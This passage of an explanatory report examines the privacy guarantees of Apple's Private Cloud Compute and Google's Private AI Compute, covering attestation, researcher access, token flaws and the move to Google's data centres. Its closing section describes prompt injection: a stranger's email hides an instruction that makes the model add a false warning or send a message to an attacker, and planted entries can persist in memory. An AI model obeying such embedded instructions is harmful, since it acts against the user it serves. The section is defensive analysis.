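where m(*B*) is the measurement and *L* is the public log. Both conditions must hold, or the phone does not send the data. This is a deterministic control with a fail-safe default, and it works before the email has left the phone.

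The phone cannot observe step 7. Dittmar and colleagues explain that no cryptographic protocol can force a node to delete data it has read, so deletion depends on the node's software. Attestation shows only that the node is running a listed release. Someone still has to examine that release to confirm that it deletes the data.

### What researchers can inspect

Apple publishes the compiled software for every production release, along with source code for some security-critical components. It also provides a Virtual Research Environment, which runs a slightly modified version of the node's software on a Mac. SecurityWeek reports that Apple offers between $50,000 and $1 million for serious flaws.

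This access has already led to one significant repair. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a researcher used the research environment to find a flaw in the software that sets up the nodes, and Apple paid $150,000 for the finding. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an attacker with a privileged position on the network might have been able to use the flaw to leak sensitive information, and Apple has fixed it. Users could not have learned of this flaw through attestation because it was in the approved software.

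Dittmar and colleagues studied the service from the user's side and sent it more than 40,000 requests. They confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol. They also found that answers did not depend on earlier requests, as expected if the nodes keep nothing, although a node could store requests without letting them affect its answers.

The tokens did not work as well as Apple's documentation said. A one-time token could be valid for two to five requests, and the service accepted tokens from another device. It also skipped a check of the long-lived token's signature. Another design detail could let someone link a user's requests to each other, but only the node that processes a request receives all the information needed to do this.

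None of these weaknesses reveals the text of an email to an outsider. The skipped signature check is still worrying because it appears in Apple's published source code, so a researcher who had read only that code would have wrongly concluded that the running service performs it. Apple responded to the findings by clarifying its documentation but did not change the protocol or checks.

Users also had little control over when their data went to PCC. Devices chose between the local and cloud models without telling the user, and no setting limited Apple's AI features to local models. Dittmar and colleagues write that turning on these features sends all of a user's emails to PCC. Their own list of features suggests that less is sent, since it shows Mail creating automatic previews on the device and using PCC only for suggested replies and summaries the user requests.

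### What users still take on trust

Husain and Nguyen built a small experiment to show that identifying a program does not reveal what it does. They simulated Apple Reference Image, a system that uses PCC to certify that a photograph came from an iPhone's camera. To do this, the node has to read the raw image. The researchers wrote two programs for the simulated service and entered both in their own version of the public log. One processed photographs normally, while the other also kept a gradient, a set of numbers used to train a model.

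Both programs passed the same checks and returned identical files for all 27 test photographs, so the user's device would have had no sign that anything was wrong. About 48 kilobytes of retained numbers were enough to reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel version of a photograph almost perfectly, with an error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ per pixel.

The experiment did not use Apple's software, and the researchers do not suggest that Apple trains on these photographs. On the real service, the extra code would have to appear in a published release and would need a way to store the numbers or send them out. Apple would therefore risk discovery, which is a real deterrent. But this protection depends on people reading the software, which the phone's check cannot replace.

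The compiled programs are hard to read because, as Dittmar and colleagues point out, they lack the names that help researchers follow them. Nobody outside Apple can rebuild the programs from source to check that they match it. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after entering it in the log, so a phone may send data to software that outsiders have not yet been able to inspect. If a bad release leaked data, the log would preserve evidence of the release but could not recover the data.

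Users must also trust Apple's certificates for the hardware, and trust Apple and the relay company not to share information that would link internet addresses to requests. Apple promises less privacy for certified photographs. According to Husain and Nguyen, Apple's privacy notice says PCC sends sensor identifiers and some photo metadata to Apple, which may keep certain records even after the user turns the feature off. The notice also says Apple cannot access the raw photograph.

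### Google's use of protected memory

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* names two Pixel phone features that use the service, Magic Cue's suggestions and the Recorder app's summaries. Like Apple's, the service hides internet addresses behind outside relays and uses anonymous tokens, but it protects the data on the server differently.

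Apple's original nodes are custom-built servers on which Apple controls everything from the chip to the model. Google instead relies partly on a trusted execution environment, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the host, the software that manages the rest of the machine. An administrator who controls the host should not be able to read the program's data. Google's technical brief says the service uses AMD's version of this technology. The models run on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, for which Google built a hardened platform that it considers comparable.

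| Service | Main hardware | How it keeps the operator out |
|---|---|---|
| PCC in Apple's data centres | Apple's own chips | The whole server runs only approved software and has no administrator access |
| PCC on Google Cloud, since 2026 | Intel processors and NVIDIA AI chips | Protected memory, with Apple's rules applied to the host as well |
| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google's TPUs | Protected memory on the processors and a hardened platform for the TPUs |

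Protected memory makes a secret harder to reach but doesn't guarantee that it stays secret. InfoQ (2025) relays a reader's comment that research papers describe attacks on such hardware and that its manufacturer holds the keys. Ordinary processor flaws also remain a concern. In November 2026, *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported three that could expose data between programs on a virtual machine.

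Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its design and selected components (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2025). The firm found that timing differences at the relay could reveal users' identities under certain conditions. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google rated the risk low because traffic from many simultaneous users would make such an attack difficult.

In September 2026 Google announced plans to move its Private AI Compute service away from stateless computation. The service had erased everything when a task ended, so an assistant could not continue a conversation on another device. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a planned encrypted store for each user, with the keys held only on that user's devices. During a request, the server would decrypt the memory in an isolated area, save any additions and encrypt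 it again. If this works as planned, Google could store the memory without being able to read it, but a flaw in the server could expose more than one request. Google also published a tamper-proof record of its server software, which devices will be able to check before they send data.

### New models on Google's servers

PCC changed in June 2026, when Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced a new generation of Apple models built with the technology behind Google's Gemini. For the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use, these models run on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. Apple still runs its own servers as well (InfoQ, 2026).

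Press reports, such as Stan's (2026) *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, described the new Siri as running on a custom Gemini model. Apple's executives distinguished it from Google's own assistant, explaining in MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation* that Siri uses neither the Gemini app nor the systems that serve Gemini to Google's customers.

The older models were a weakness of PCC. In tests that ended in early March 2026, Dittmar and colleagues found Gemini 3 Pro Preview 16.7% to 22.8% ahead of Apple's cloud model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Those results do not apply to the new models.

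Moving to Google's data centres makes user data harder to protect, because Google's staff must now be kept out as well as Apple's. Apple still decides which software may run, and its devices accept no other. The host software must also meet the rules on transparency and administrator access, because Apple does not rely on protected memory alone. Attestation of components that could leak data if compromised depends on hardware from at least two independent vendors. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google developed the host software as open source, which should make it easier to inspect than Apple's compiled releases.

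Husain and Nguyen point out that users now depend on more vendors, firmware and supply chains. Requiring two independent vendors makes it harder for a single dishonest one to steal data, but a flaw in any of several products may now affect security.

Apple also acknowledged that the Google Cloud version would reach its full protections only gradually, during a summer preview. It promised an updated security guide and access to live research nodes later in the year. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that in July, iOS 26 and iOS 27 began asking users for permission before features send data to Google's servers. Dittmar and colleagues had found no such choice for requests to Apple's own servers.

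### Instructions inside the user's own data

Suppose the email in the earlier example comes from a stranger and contains a hidden instruction to add a false warning to the summary. The phone encrypts the whole email, including the instruction, checks the node's software and sends the email to the correct node. The node then puts the stranger's instruction in the same context as the user's request, so the model can still follow the instruction even when every protection in PCC works correctly.

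Attestation confirms which software and model are running, but the attacker has not changed either. The attacker does not need access to Apple's servers, because the result goes back to the user's phone. Running Copilot's model on a private server would not have prevented EchoLeak, since the data left through the user's browser.

Apple's new cloud models can also use tools. If a prompt injection leads a model to request that a message be sent to the attacker, deleting the context from the server will not retrieve the message once it has been sent.

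Statelessness stops an injected instruction from remaining on the node and affecting a later request. However, the email containing the instruction is still on the phone, which may send the email again with the next question. Google's planned memory could also preserve a false fact or instruction between sessions, and encryption would protect the planted entry along with the genuine ones.

Strict privacy can make attacks harder to investigate. Apple cannot search old requests for a newly discovered injection because it does not have them, much as Cowork's virtual machine hides activity from a company's security software. Any search for planted instructions therefore has to happen on the user's device or in the approved software on the node, while the text is still there.
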